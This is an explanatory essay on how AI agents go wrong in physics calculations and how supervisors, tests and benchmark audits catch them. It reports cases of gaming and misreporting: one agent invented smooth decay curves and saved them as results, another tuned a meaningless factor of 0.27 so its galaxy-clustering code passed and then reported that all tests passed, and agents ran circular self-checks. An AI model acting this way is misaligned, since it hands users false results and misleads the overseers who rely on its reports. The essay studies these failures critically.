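- **The limit H = 0.** In a universe that does not expand, the missing term is zero anyway, so the two versions agree exactly.
- **The quadratic potential.** This is the textbook case with a known answer, and the faulty version reproduces it for the ripples.

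As with the pendulum, rereading the algebra doesn't help either. A checker has to test the background itself, for instance by plotting ρ against a in the quartic case and seeing that ρ does not fall as a increases.

Hell and Thiele's worked example has an even better test. The terms with one power of the disturbance δφ add up to −a³(φ̈ + 3Hφ̇ + V′)δφ, which should be zero. If the agent substitutes its faulty equation, φ̈ = −V′, the sum is −3a³Hφ̇δφ instead. This happens for any potential, so the test reveals the error even in the quadratic case, where the answer is right. It can't reveal an error in the action, because the test and the background equation are both derived from the action.

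Hell and Thiele rated Claude at the level of a first-year graduate student. They worried more about its failures to apply the background equations than about its misreadings, but expected an experienced supervisor to catch those failures. They could reasonably expect this of themselves, since they had written the problems and knew the solutions, but they did not test whether a supervisor without the solutions would do the same. Such a supervisor would have almost nothing to notice in the quadratic case.

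### A nucleus treated one particle at a time

An agent can also replace the required equations with simpler ones. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from nuclear physics. For the benchmark, more than 20 research groups at Peking University contributed 30 published papers whose main results come from computer calculations. An agent received a paper and a list of the numbers to reproduce, and had to write the program from scratch. Experts had already reproduced each paper, so the agent's numbers could be compared with theirs.

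One task required the Skyrme–Hartree–Fock method, which treats the protons and neutrons in a nucleus much as the Hartree–Fock method treats electrons. The program calculates an average field that acts on the particles, then recalculates it as they respond. The full equations also include a coupling between a particle's spin and its orbit, and an effective mass that differs from a free particle's mass.

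The agent instead solved the Schrödinger equation for one particle at a time in a fixed potential, which is close to a textbook exercise. The total binding energies and radii of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, when the task allowed an error of 0.5 MeV. For comparison, removing a proton or neutron from a typical nucleus takes about 8 MeV.

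As with the quadratic potential, some outputs hardly depend on what the agent left out. A fixed well of sensible depth and width holds the particles in about the right volume, so a checker can learn little from the radius about whether the field responds to the particles. The individual energies depend directly on that response. Someone who asked only for radii and binding energies might have accepted the program, and anyone who then used it to predict which energies a nucleus can absorb would have been badly misled.

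Other errors in the study were much easier to see. In one program, a missing factor of i, the square root of −1, turned a whole array of results into "not a number". In another, a missing step in a Fourier transform shifted a laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds, which left the output window practically empty. In a third case, a paper on the strong force used k for the tension of the "string" between two quarks, and the agent mistook it for κ, a parameter in modern programs for the same kind of calculation.

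In the worst cases, agents invented results. When one agent could not get a simulation of quantum spins to work, it generated smooth decay curves from preset constants and saved them in the required format. The files looked complete, and a checker could detect the invention only by reading the code or comparing the results with the reference values.

Qiu and colleagues gave 60 percent of the marks for numerical accuracy, 30 percent for correct code, and 5 percent each for understanding the method and for completeness. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78 out of 100 for understanding but only 21 for accuracy, and 34 overall. No agent scored above 90 on all four criteria in any task. Anyone judging these agents by their descriptions of the method would have greatly overrated them. The agents almost never checked intermediate values against known limits or tried a special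 case with a known solution.

GPT-5.3-Codex is several generations old, and newer agents do better on comparable work. In *FrontierPhysics*, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) gave 22 language models 56 projects taken from physicists' own research, without showing them the original papers. Physicists reviewed 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra and found that the main problem was a lack of rigour rather than outright physics mistakes. It was the most common fault, appearing in 48 percent of the failed runs. A typical form was circular verification, where the agent's test of its result relies on the same wrong assumption as the result. In the scalar field example, this would mean solving φ̈ + V′ = 0 by a second numerical method and reporting that the two solutions agree.

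### Whether a right answer should pass

Hell and Thiele's rule for missing equations gives more weight to the answer than to the derivation. Some tests, such as *StudyBench* (2026), go further. *StudyBench* uses olympiad problems in physics and astronomy, and a language model compares the answers when simpler methods fail. The model is instructed to accept a matching answer "even if the reasoning was imperfect" and to reject a wrong final value even if the derivation was correct.

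There is a reasonable case for this. Someone who needs the quadratic action of a theory can use a correct one however Claude arrived at it. Answers are also easier to compare than derivations, and graders disagree about them less. Physicists also leave out steps themselves. The human graders in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a test on problems from the International Physics Olympiad, did not deduct marks for small gaps that an expert could easily fill. They admit that this criterion is somewhat subjective.

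Grading derivations also introduces errors. In the study by You and colleagues, a run passed only if its numbers were correct and it met a set of essential scientific conditions, which a language model checked. Experts reviewed the 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra and concluded that nine had been wrongly marked as failures. Correcting those raised the pass rate from 14.9 to 20.2 percent. The choice of grader also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 graded work by other Claude models more leniently than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

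Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *PhysElite*, arguing that an answer is too little evidence and that in physics the derivation reveals more. They score the two separately on olympiad-level problems and accept any valid route, not just the reference solution. xAI's Grok 4.2 had the most correct answers, 33.7 percent against 28.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude scored higher on derivations, 49.6 against 47.6. That lead is small, and Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the three judges.

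The results of You and colleagues are stronger evidence that the two kinds of grading differ. Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent in their test, got all the required numbers right in 45.8 percent of its runs, but it also met the essential conditions in only 27.4 percent of its runs. About four in ten of its numerically correct runs therefore failed a condition that the task's author considered necessary for valid research. The proportion was nearly the same for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, where the two figures were 39.3 and 23.2 percent. Some of these conditions go beyond the derivation, so the figures do not measure unsound reasoning alone.

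Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tested derivations more directly by asking language models to derive published results in theoretical physics. They did not accept a correct final expression by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 43 of 63 problems. Of the 31 parts it got wrong, 20 were incomplete derivations or conclusions, such as a result stated without the independent derivation that the problem asked for. An answer-only grader could have passed many of these, and running a program can't supply a missing argument, although it can correct a wrong coefficient.

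Asking why a step is missing resolves much of the disagreement. A physicist working with the quadratic potential may write that V″ is constant, so the background field is not needed. That derivation is complete without a solution to the background equation. An agent that leaves the equation out without noticing that V″ is constant reaches the same answer by luck. Graders who see only the final expression can't tell the two derivations apart, and a strict grader with a checklist could wrongly fail the physicist.

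Hell and Thiele's rule is fair for counting how many of the nine expressions were usable, but too generous for deciding how far to trust Claude with a tenth. A pass that depended on a convenient feature of the problem may not carry over, so 15 out of 36 is the better figure for a physicist making that decision. In new research there is also no known answer to compare with, as Hsu's readers found when they had to work out what his criterion tested, so a checker has to rely on the derivation and the cross-checks. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a test of reproducing research in several disciplines, accordingly requires results from a correctly built procedure that others can verify.

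A practical way to tell luck from understanding is to change the problem, for example from φ² to φ⁴, and check whether the derivation still works. Zhang and colleagues built 43 problems this way. They altered a condition in a published calculation, and the language model had to work out which of the old arguments still applied. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 32 problems without tools and 34 with programs for algebra and literature search. Across all five language models in the study, these tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67, but the number of conceptual errors stayed about the same.

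## Spring 2026: code that passed its tests for the wrong reason

Code can also give correct results only by luck, and testing it on many inputs is one way to find out. In April 2026, the cosmologist Nhat-Minh Nguyen used such tests while supervising Claude Code on a galaxy-clustering program, and logged what went wrong. *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen's account of the work, reports that the tests caught most of the errors, but that the agent also made its program pass every test by using a number that has no meaning in the theory.

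### A program for galaxy clustering

The power spectrum measures how strongly galaxies cluster at each scale, labelled by a wavenumber k that is larger for shorter distances. Sound waves in the early universe left a slight excess of galaxy pairs about 500 million light-years apart, which appears in the power spectrum as a series of wiggles, each only a few percent high. Large-scale flows have since moved the galaxies and blurred this preferred distance. The blurring multiplies the wiggles by e^(−Σ²k²), where Σ is a length that describes how far the flows have carried the galaxies.

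Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light, but the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also changes the redshift. Maps made this way are distorted along the line of sight, and the blurring is stronger in that direction. If μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, Σ² becomes

Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²]Σ² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)δΣ².

Here f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and δΣ² is a smaller correction. The formula gives Σ² across the line of sight, where μ = 0, and (1 + f)²Σ² along it, where μ = 1. Since f is about 0.7 at the redshift Nguyen used for the main tests, the exponent is nearly three times as large along the line of sight as across it. If 60 percent of a wiggle's height survives across the line of sight, only 23 percent survives along it.

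Cosmologists describe this dependence on direction with a few averages. The monopole is the plain average over all directions, the quadrupole measures the main difference between directions along and across the line of sight, and the hexadecapole measures finer differences. The agent had to calculate all three for matter and for galaxies, plus three spectra in "real space", meaning without the distortion. The code for these nine spectra ran to about 2,100 lines.

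The reference code was CLASS-PT, an established program from 2021. The tests existed before the code did, so the agent always knew what output it had to produce. Nguyen also required the tests to cover several sets of cosmological parameters and banned fudge factors. Even a disagreement of 0.2 percent meant there was a real bug to find.

Nguyen logged 15 events over 12 working days and 57 sessions. The agent solved 10 of the events alone, solved 2 more faster with the help of Nguyen's observations, and depended on Nguyen for the other 3. Most of the 10 were slips in copying the method from CLASS-PT, such as storing a matrix by rows where the original stores it by columns. Each slip caused a clear disagreement, which the agent traced by comparing intermediate values.

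One of the two errors Nguyen helped with was a stray factor of h³, where h is the Hubble constant in units of 100 km/s/Mpc, about 0.67. This factor makes every value about 70 percent too low but doesn't change the shape of the curve. Comparing shapes therefore can't reveal the error, but Nguyen noticed that the size of the values was wrong.

### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

After the first 24 sessions, the real-space spectra agreed with CLASS-PT to within 1 percent, but the other six spectra were off by 8 to 86 percent. The agent adjusted coefficients for 33 sessions, about four days judging by the dates in the log. Whenever one spectrum improved, another got worse.

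The agent had designed the program for damping that is the same in every direction. The quadrupole is a weighted average over μ. If the damping does not depend on μ, the factor e^(−Σ²k²) comes out of the average and leaves a coefficient that is the same at every scale. For the wiggles in the matter quadrupole, with f = 0.7 and in the simplest approximation, that coefficient is 1.21.

If the damping depends on μ, it has to stay inside the average, and the coefficient changes with scale. Without the small δΣ² term, the coefficient falls from 1.21 at the largest scales to 0.11 where Σ²k² = 0.5, so the agent cannot reproduce this change by adjusting a fixed coefficient.

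The agent already had the information it needed. In its first sessions it had found two code paths in the CLASS-PT source, one with each kind of damping, and had picked the simpler one. Nguyen eventually suggested that the design "may be the wrong frame" and asked the agent to reconsider it, without mentioning any physics. The agent defended the design and went back to adjusting coefficients.

Nguyen then named the missing concept, direction-dependent damping, and proposed calculating the full spectrum at a set of values of μ and averaging the results numerically. The agent rewrote the program in a single session. The errors fell to 1–2 percent, and four of the six spectra passed immediately.

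Incorrect damping probably did not cause the whole error. The wiggles are only a few percent of the spectrum, so damping them wrongly seems unlikely to produce an error of 86 percent. Part of that figure may come from dividing by a reference value near zero, since the hexadecapole passes through zero and the project later changed how it measured errors there. The redesign also replaced the tables of coefficients, which would have removed any mistakes in them.

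Recognizing that the work had stalled required no knowledge of cosmology. The shared log kept the agent from trying the same thing twice, but it didn't reveal the stall, because each session recorded a new attempt that looked reasonable. Nguyen now recommends calling in a person after five to ten sessions without steady improvement. Under that rule, that would have happened around session 30 instead of session 56.

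### The number 0.27

Two quadrupoles still disagreed with CLASS-PT by 1 to 2 percent near the wiggles. The agent traced this to the leading term of the calculation, in which the wiggles P_w appear as

e^(−x)(1 + x)P_w, with x = Σ²k².

The factor 1 + x prevents double counting. For small x, e^(−x) is about 1 − x, but the corrections that the program adds separately already contain this −x. Multiplying by 1 + x cancels it in the leading term, which then begins 1 − x²/2.

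The agent put an adjustable number α into the 1 + x correction and tried values between 0 and 1. With α = 0.27, the largest error in any of the nine spectra fell below 1 percent, so the agent saved the change and reported that all tests passed.

If α multiplied the x, as seems most likely, the theory requires it to be exactly 1. With 0.27, the leading term begins 1 − 0.73x, and the program counts most of the first-order damping twice. The underlying error was that the leading term still used the same damping in every direction, which is correct in real space but not for the quadrupoles. The value 0.27 was apparently a compromise that made the good real-space spectra slightly worse and the bad quadrupoles slightly better, until all of them were within 1 percent. This was possible because the wiggles are so small that even a large mistake in their damping changes the total by only about a percent.

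A compromise like this fits only the case it was tuned for. In a simplified calculation of the leading term, again with f = 0.7, the wiggles in the quadrupole are correct with α = 0.57 at x = 0.1 but with α = −0.55 at x = 0.5, so no single value works even within one spectrum. The best compromise also changes from one cosmology to the next. Stronger clustering makes Σ² larger, so the same k corresponds to a larger x, and the growth rate f depends on the amount of matter and the redshift. Cosmologists use such programs to find which cosmology fits the observed galaxies, and an error that varies between cosmologies can lead them to the wrong one.

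Nguyen states that α would fail at other cosmologies but gives no measured error for it at any of them. Nguyen also says that tests at several cosmologies had been running from the start but that α was caught another way, and doesn't explain why those tests missed it.

The paper gives two accounts of how α was exposed. In one, Nguyen asked the agent what α corresponded to in the derivation, or whether it came from the CLASS-PT source, and the agent confirmed that it came from neither. In the other, the decisive step was setting α to zero, which pushed the real-space errors above 1 percent and suggested that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. Both may have happened, but the trial is weaker evidence. It shows only that the program relies on α, since setting a correct coefficient to zero would also spoil the agreement. Asking where α came from distinguishes a fudge factor from a legitimate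 coefficient.

Nguyen then pointed out that the leading term needed the same direction-dependent damping as the rest of the program. The agent changed three lines, and all nine spectra passed without a tuned number. By then α had been in the program for 50 minutes. The damping formula that replaced α has more than one derivation, according to *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum* (2026), which describes another program that uses the formula.

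The rule against fudge factors was in force throughout, but the agent had treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. The theory does have free parameters that cosmologists fit to data, such as the numbers that describe how closely galaxies follow the underlying matter, and each stands for a specific physical effect. Tuning alone doesn't make a number a fudge factor, so a rule that only forbids tuned corrections leaves room for argument. It was easier to object when Claude smoothed the uncertainty band in Schwartz's plot, because nothing in the theory allowed for that. Nguyen suggests making both checks on α routine, so an agent must name the physical quantity behind each new parameter and rerun the tests with that parameter at a limiting value.

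### When the reference code is approximate

A reference code can also be less accurate than the program it is meant to test. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (Philcox, 2026) compared CLASS-PT, which Philcox helped write, with a new program that treats direction-dependent damping more fully. Over roughly the range of scales that Nguyen tested, the two differed by up to 1 percent in the monopole and up to 4 percent in the quadrupole and hexadecapole. Much of the difference arose because CLASS-PT uses direction-independent damping inside some of its integrals.

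A program with better physics could therefore fail a test that requires agreement with CLASS-PT to within 1 percent, and an agent could then pass only by making the physics worse. In analyses of real data, adjusting the theory's free parameters usually compensates for such differences, which is one reason the approximation has been acceptable.

Philcox explained the disagreement without tuning anything. With the damping switched off in both programs, they agreed to 0.2 percent, so most of the difference had to come from the damping. Philcox then gave the new program the same approximations as CLASS-PT, which reduced the difference to about 0.3 percent. Three smaller effects, including CLASS-PT's finite range of k, accounted for the rest, down to the level of numerical noise. Each correction had a known cause and a size that Philcox could calculate in advance, whereas the agent had tuned α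 to remove the disagreement.

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts the pattern of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The goal was to match the established program CLASS to within 0.1 percent, because CLASS typically agrees that closely with CAMB, another established program. For a while, Claude tested its work at only one set of parameters, and the finished program still does not match CLASS well enough everywhere. Mishra-Sharma, who is not a specialist in these programs, says Claude spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have seen at once.

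### Two errors that cancel in iron

A published value can be as misleading as a reference code. An electric current in magnetised iron drifts sideways even without an external magnetic field, and the anomalous Hall conductivity measures this effect. An often-cited calculation puts it at about −751 siemens per centimetre. In *From Experiments to Expertise*, Huang (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 calculate it three times, with notes from each attempt available to the next. The third attempt gave −771.5, within 3 percent of the published value.

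One step of the calculation replaces the electrons' quantum states with a smaller set that reproduces the originals exactly up to a chosen energy limit. The conductivity depends strongly on states near the Fermi energy, the highest energy the electrons fill, so the limit should be well above it. The Fermi energy here was about 17.5 electronvolts (eV), and the agent tried four limits on the same basic grid.

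| Upper limit (eV) | Conductivity (siemens per centimetre) |
|---|---|
| 17 | −921 |
| 17.5 | −668 |
| 18.5 | −628 |
| 20 | −626 |

The result hardly changes between 18.5 and 20 eV, which indicates that a limit in this range is high enough. A limit of 17 eV is clearly too low. But the agent preferred 17 eV because using a finer grid at that limit changed the result from −921 to −771.5, the closest it had come to the published value. It also recorded the advice to keep the limit low.

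With a sufficient limit and the basic grid, the conductivity was 16 percent too small, so the faulty limit had been compensating for some other shortfall. Huang attributes the good agreement to the effects of the limit and the grid refinement cancelling out. No run combined a sufficient limit with the finer grid, so nobody knows what conductivity this set-up would give with both correct.

A convergence test can expose such a cancellation. This means varying a setting that exists only in the calculation, not in the iron, and checking that the answer stops changing. The agent had run this test, but it judged the four results by their distance from the published value. A later review session, also by Claude, recognised the mistake and replaced the advice. In six further calculations for iron, the agent still chose 17 eV, even when it had read the correction, because the best earlier result had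 used that setting.

For nickel, the notes contained no earlier result for the agent to copy. It started from a limit of 20 eV and came within 1 percent of the published value, though Huang concedes that cancelling errors may have helped there too.

### A straight line through a curve

Sometimes a calculation gives the same numbers on every rerun, but someone draws the wrong conclusion from them. In a separate study, *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined a 2016 paper on transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony atoms. The agent calculated how fast a layer of arsenic vibrates at three long wavelengths. It drew a straight line through the three frequencies and extended it to infinite wavelength, where the line reached a frequency of −22 cm⁻¹. By convention, a negative frequency represents a vibration that grows instead of oscillating,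 which would make the layer unstable.

A workshop reviewer found the error by reading the paper. The vibration bends the layer, and the frequency of a bending vibration should grow roughly as the square of the wavenumber q at long wavelengths. If the frequency is aq², a straight line through the points at q₁ and q₂ reaches q = 0 at −aq₁q₂. This is negative for every positive a, so the line would indicate an instability even in a stable layer.

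Rerunning the simulation would have produced the same frequencies and the same line. The output did contain a sign of the error. The frequencies should obey a symmetry exactly, but they violated it by about 5 to 25 cm⁻¹, when none of them was larger than about 14 cm⁻¹. The agent's main conclusion, that the smallest of the transistors would not perform as the 2016 paper predicted, relied on other calculations and still held after the correction.

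Running calculations can also reveal faults that readers miss. In the same study, agents tried to reproduce 111 published papers and raised 88 substantial objections, 85 of which came up only after they had run a calculation. Huang acknowledges that this share is high partly because journal referees had already read the papers and removed much of what reading can find. The agent's own manuscript had not been refereed, and a reader found faults in it that the calculations had not revealed.

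### New numbers and new physics

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that running a program on more inputs does little to reveal accidental agreement if the inputs are all of the same kind. They gave language models 436 textbook problems on the atmosphere, required each answer to be a program, and ran the programs. When they changed only the numbers in a problem, accuracy stayed almost the same.

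On 670 multiple-choice problems from another test, language models scored 20 to 39 percentage points lower, after a correction for guessing, when they had to calculate the answer without seeing the options. Excluding questions with faulty answer keys reduced the drop to 12 to 27 points. When the options were visible, a model that had calculated a wrong value could still choose the nearest option and get the mark.

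Ran and colleagues also altered single physical conditions so that the usual method no longer applied. In one problem, two balls slide towards each other on a frictionless surface at equal speed. The Earth's rotation deflects both, and the question is how fast they must go to just miss each other. Let S be the distance between their centres at the start, d their diameter, and c a constant that depends on latitude. The usual method assumes a small deflection and gives

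v = cS²/4d,

while the exact answer is

v = c(S² − d²)/4d.

For balls 4 centimetres across and a metre apart, the approximate formula differs from the correct answer by 0.16 percent, so a program that uses it would pass any number of tests with widely separated balls. At a distance of 8 centimetres, its answer is 33 percent too high. Of 27 attempts by nine configurations of language models, 18 gave exactly this wrong speed. As with the small-angle pendulum, only tests outside the range where the approximation holds reveal the error.

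Another altered problem concerned winds at 80 degrees north, where the curvature of the Earth matters. In 12 of 27 attempts, the program treated the Earth as flat. One of these programs took the latitude and the Earth's radius as inputs but never used them. Changing the latitude would have exposed this, because the answer would have stayed the same. Ran and colleagues applied this kind of check to their own 436 reference programs, changing each input in turn, and found 62 with at least one input that had no effect. They treated these as programs to recheck, not as proven errors.

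### Supervision or capability

Nguyen concludes that whether the program could be trusted depended mainly on the design of the supervision, not on the capability of the language model. The project can't establish this, because it had only one kind of agent, one supervisor and one set of rules. The ban on fudge factors and the tests at several cosmologies were both in place when the agent introduced α, but it took a physicist who knew which numbers belong in the theory to stop it. That is better evidence for expert attention than for any particular protocol.

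The classification of the 15 events is also uncertain, as Nguyen acknowledges. The log does not record who proposed each fix, so the division between agent and physicist rests partly on memory. A second pass over the log agreed with the first on the level of intervention in 12 of the 15 cases. The main text lists the h³ error among those Nguyen helped solve faster, but the appendix table says the agent solved it alone and lists a different error in its place. The table also counts 11 events as the agent's own, including the introduction of α. By a stricter count there were only 13 events. Because Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, the record contains no case where the physicist's intuition was wrong or slower than the agent.

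More capable agents might not need the same help. Nguyen used versions of Claude from spring 2026, and leaves open whether a stronger language model would check what α means without prompting. Ran and colleagues' results on altered problems suggest that capability matters a great deal. The weakest language model failed 36 percent of the altered versions of problems it could solve in their original form, while the strongest failed 3 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the strongest model, because GPT-5.5 proposed most of the alterations and a leading language model had to solve each altered problem before it entered the test.

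The language models of late 2026 are stronger, but GPT-6 Astra still relied on circular checks in the physics projects of You and colleagues. Philcox's calculation, which used versions of Claude up to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, also involved a lot of human direction, with more than 8,000 prompts in about 50 sessions. Philcox does not report how many of those prompts corrected an error and how many set the next task.

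## Autumn 2026: experts' own answers turn out to contain errors

An answer key can be wrong, just as a reference code can be less accurate than the program it is meant to test. In September and October 2026, two groups of physicists rechecked questions that language models had apparently failed and found that most of the apparent failures came from errors in the question, the official answer or the marking.

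The first group, mostly at Yale University, wanted to know why the strongest language models seemed poor at physics on well-known benchmarks when physicists who used such models every day had a much better opinion of them. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 percent on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and 32 percent on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges. To explain the discrepancy, Ansari and colleagues had faculty members and graduate researchers examine six benchmarks.

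### Sorting 250 rejected answers

The reviewers sorted each apparent failure into one of three classes. A model error meant that the question was sound and the reference answer correct, but the language model's answer was wrong. A grader error meant that the marking program had rejected a correct answer. A benchmark error meant that the question or the reference answer was faulty, for example because the question left out an assumption that the answer depended on.

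On four of the benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 502 questions, and the grading programs rejected 250 of its answers. Doctoral students in physics reviewed the rejected answers. Each student chose an area of expertise and could skip up to 15 questions outside it. Two students separately reviewed 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. The reviewers attributed 143 of the 250 rejections to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 12 to the language model.

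For the other two benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists chose problems from their own subfields, and one specialist reviewed each problem. They had to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. CritPt's official answers are secret, so its reviewers solved the problems themselves.

The figure of 12 is a minimum, because a faulty question counted as a benchmark error even if GPT-5.6 Sol had also made a mistake on it. The students saw a preliminary review written by an AI, so automation bias could have tipped some verdicts in the language model's favour. In 22 of the 56 disagreements, one of the two students had blamed the language model. Counting all 22 against it would bring the total to at most 34, still a small part of the 250.

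Several of the published examples are easy to check. One question concerns four stars seen by two observers in relative motion, and asks for

(1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄),

where θ₁₄ is the angle the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4. The reference answer was −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither half of the fraction can be negative, and nor can the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 2 − √2, about 0.59.

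That is correct, because the ratio of (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) to (1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂) is the same for every observer. The first observer sees six equal angles, so the ratio is 1. The second sees θ₁₂ = 90° and θ₂₃ = 135°, which makes the requested fraction 1/(1 + √2/2), or 2 − √2. According to the reviewer, the reference solution had the right algebraic expression but made an arithmetic error in the last line. The error gave a negative result, which is impossible for this fraction, so checking the sign would have caught it.

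Another error in a reference answer was harder to see because the answer agrees with what students learn. Textbooks teach that a weight on a spring comes to rest fastest without overshooting at a particular amount of friction, called critical damping. The question was whether the weight can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner with less friction, and the reference answer was no. But under critical damping, the displacement of a weight released from rest is proportional to (1 + ωt)e^(−ωt), where ω is the spring's natural frequency. This expression approaches zero but never reaches it, whereas with any less friction the weight passes through equilibrium after a finite time. The reference answer would be right only if the question included the words "without overshooting", which it doesn't.

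Missing conventions also made some questions ambiguous. A CritPt problem on the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes a magnetic material, asked for an energy to three decimal places but did not say whether to represent the spins with Pauli matrices or with spin operators, which are half as large. Physicists use both. The energy contains products of two spins, so the two conventions give values that differ by a factor of four.

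The grader errors had little to do with physics. In one problem, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth ball rests on top, each of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. The program awarded zero, even though the two expressions are equal. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both use fixed rules to compare formulas, false alarms of this kind outnumbered all other errors.

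### Scores before and after correction

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |

The scores are averages over four attempts at each question. The two "after" figures do not mean the same thing, because the reviewers treated the benchmarks differently.

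The correction removed 86 faulty questions from Humanity's Last Exam and repaired none. GPT-5.6 Sol earned credit equivalent to about 95 questions before the correction and 91 after it, so its percentage score rose only because there were fewer questions. The reviewers had also checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Removing such questions is bound to raise its score, and faulty questions that it happened to pass stayed in. The corrected score of 78.7 percent therefore depends on whether the reviewers were right to call those 86 questions faulty.

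CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence. It covers the theory of solids and other many-particle systems, and was written by specialists, including Haining Pan, who had marked GPT-4's Hartree–Fock calculations. The reviewers examined all 50 questions, whether or not GPT-5.6 Sol had answered correctly, and found faults in 30. They dropped one and repaired the other 29, mostly by correcting a wrong answer or stating a missing assumption. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from about 30 out of 50 to 43 out of 49. However, the wording of many questions had changed, so this is not an exact before-and-after comparison either.

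GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83 percent on the original wording of the 56 CritPt problems the reviewers covered, and 87.5 percent on the 54 they kept. Most of the gap between these scores and the published 32 percent must come from the official answers or from how the benchmark's operators mark responses. Outsiders can't tell which while the official answers remain secret. The reviewers could use AI tools to work out their own answers if they verified the results, so an error shared by the reviewers and the model could have inflated the new score.

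### What GPT-5.6 Sol still got wrong

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 45 questions across the six benchmarks correctly at most once in four attempts. Ansari and colleagues looked for patterns in these questions.

Sometimes the AI did the physics correctly but reported a different quantity from the one requested. One problem asked for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams in quantum field theory. In all four attempts, the AI found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals, which gives 35/384 instead of 192. Physicists normally add the reciprocals because they divide each diagram by its symmetry factor. A checker who rereads the question will see the error at once, because the factors are positive whole numbers and their sum can't be less than 1.

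It also drew conclusions that fail in a limiting case. In a problem about electrons on a lattice, it accepted in all four attempts that the system was superconducting. But the question allowed the rate of hopping between sites to be zero, in which case the electrons can't move and so can't carry a current, even if they form pairs.

The third pattern was using a correct result without checking its conditions. In one question, a projectile explodes in flight. Students learn that the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path, and all four attempts applied this rule to the places where the fragments land. This works if the fragments all land at the same moment. But if a shell bursts at its highest point, at a height h, into two equal halves, one going straight up and the other straight down relative to the shell, each at a speed of √(2gh), they land at different times.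 Both halves keep the shell's horizontal speed, but from then on they take on average 41 percent longer to land than the unbroken shell would have, so the midpoint between their landing places is 41 percent farther from the point below the explosion than the rule predicts.

On another problem, three of the four attempts took a minus sign from a published paper. The paper was right, but it calculated a related quantity with the opposite sign. The error resembles the one in Schwartz's factorization formula. A checker who looks up the paper will find the minus sign there and may accept it.

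### Fifty unpublished problems

Even after researchers repair an old benchmark, a language model may have seen its questions before. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, instead asked colleagues for problems whose answers nobody had published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting 50 problems, which range from fluid flow and microbial ecology to particle physics and black holes.

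The organisers asked contributors for the hardest problems they could think of whose answers were easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. They kept problems even if an AI could solve them. A few contributors supplied results from their private notes. More often, contributors changed something in a calculation from one of their recent papers, such as the number of dimensions, so that the old answer no longer applied. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because known techniques are enough to solve them.

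To avoid arguments about equivalent formulas, the organisers had each agent put given values into its formula and report the resulting number, which a program could compare with the reference value. Each agent attempted the set once with internet access and once without, and received no hints.

With internet access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for $116 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and three cheaper agents solved between 21 and 34. Without internet access, GPT-6 Astra solved 46, and two of its three additional failures were problems it wrongly rejected as impossible. Each agent ran only once, so chance may have affected the scores somewhat, but not enough to change the finding that the best two can solve nearly all the problems.

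In one of the easier problems, a solver can make a mistake with a convention and still get the right number. Two species of microbe follow different laws of growth, and the abundance of each fluctuates with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The task is to compare the sample volumes needed for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one cell. The abundance of the first species follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that a sample of volume V is empty is 1/(1 + V), and V must be 19. The second species spends more time near extinction and needs a sample about 3.2 times as large.

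Such growth equations have two common conventions for the random term, Itô's and Stratonovich's, and the problem specifies Itô's. With Itô's convention, the noise strength for the first species is 1. Someone who used Stratonovich's would get a noise strength of 2, which the problem rules out, but would still arrive at 3.2, because the average and the variance alone determine the shape of both distributions.

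The one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve, with at most five terms and no derivative above the first order. The intended equation contains derivatives of order 1/5 and 1/3 and a term that depends on the function's value one unit of time earlier. Chandra and colleagues admit that this "plays upon" the phrase "differential equation" and might seem unfair. They kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to bend their starting assumptions to make sense of data. Under the Yale group's rules, it might have counted as a benchmark error.

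### The answers that the contributors corrected

GPT-6 Astra's score was initially lower, at nearly 90 percent, according to Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. To find out what the agent was struggling with, the organisers gave it the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked it to work out where it had gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra answered that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

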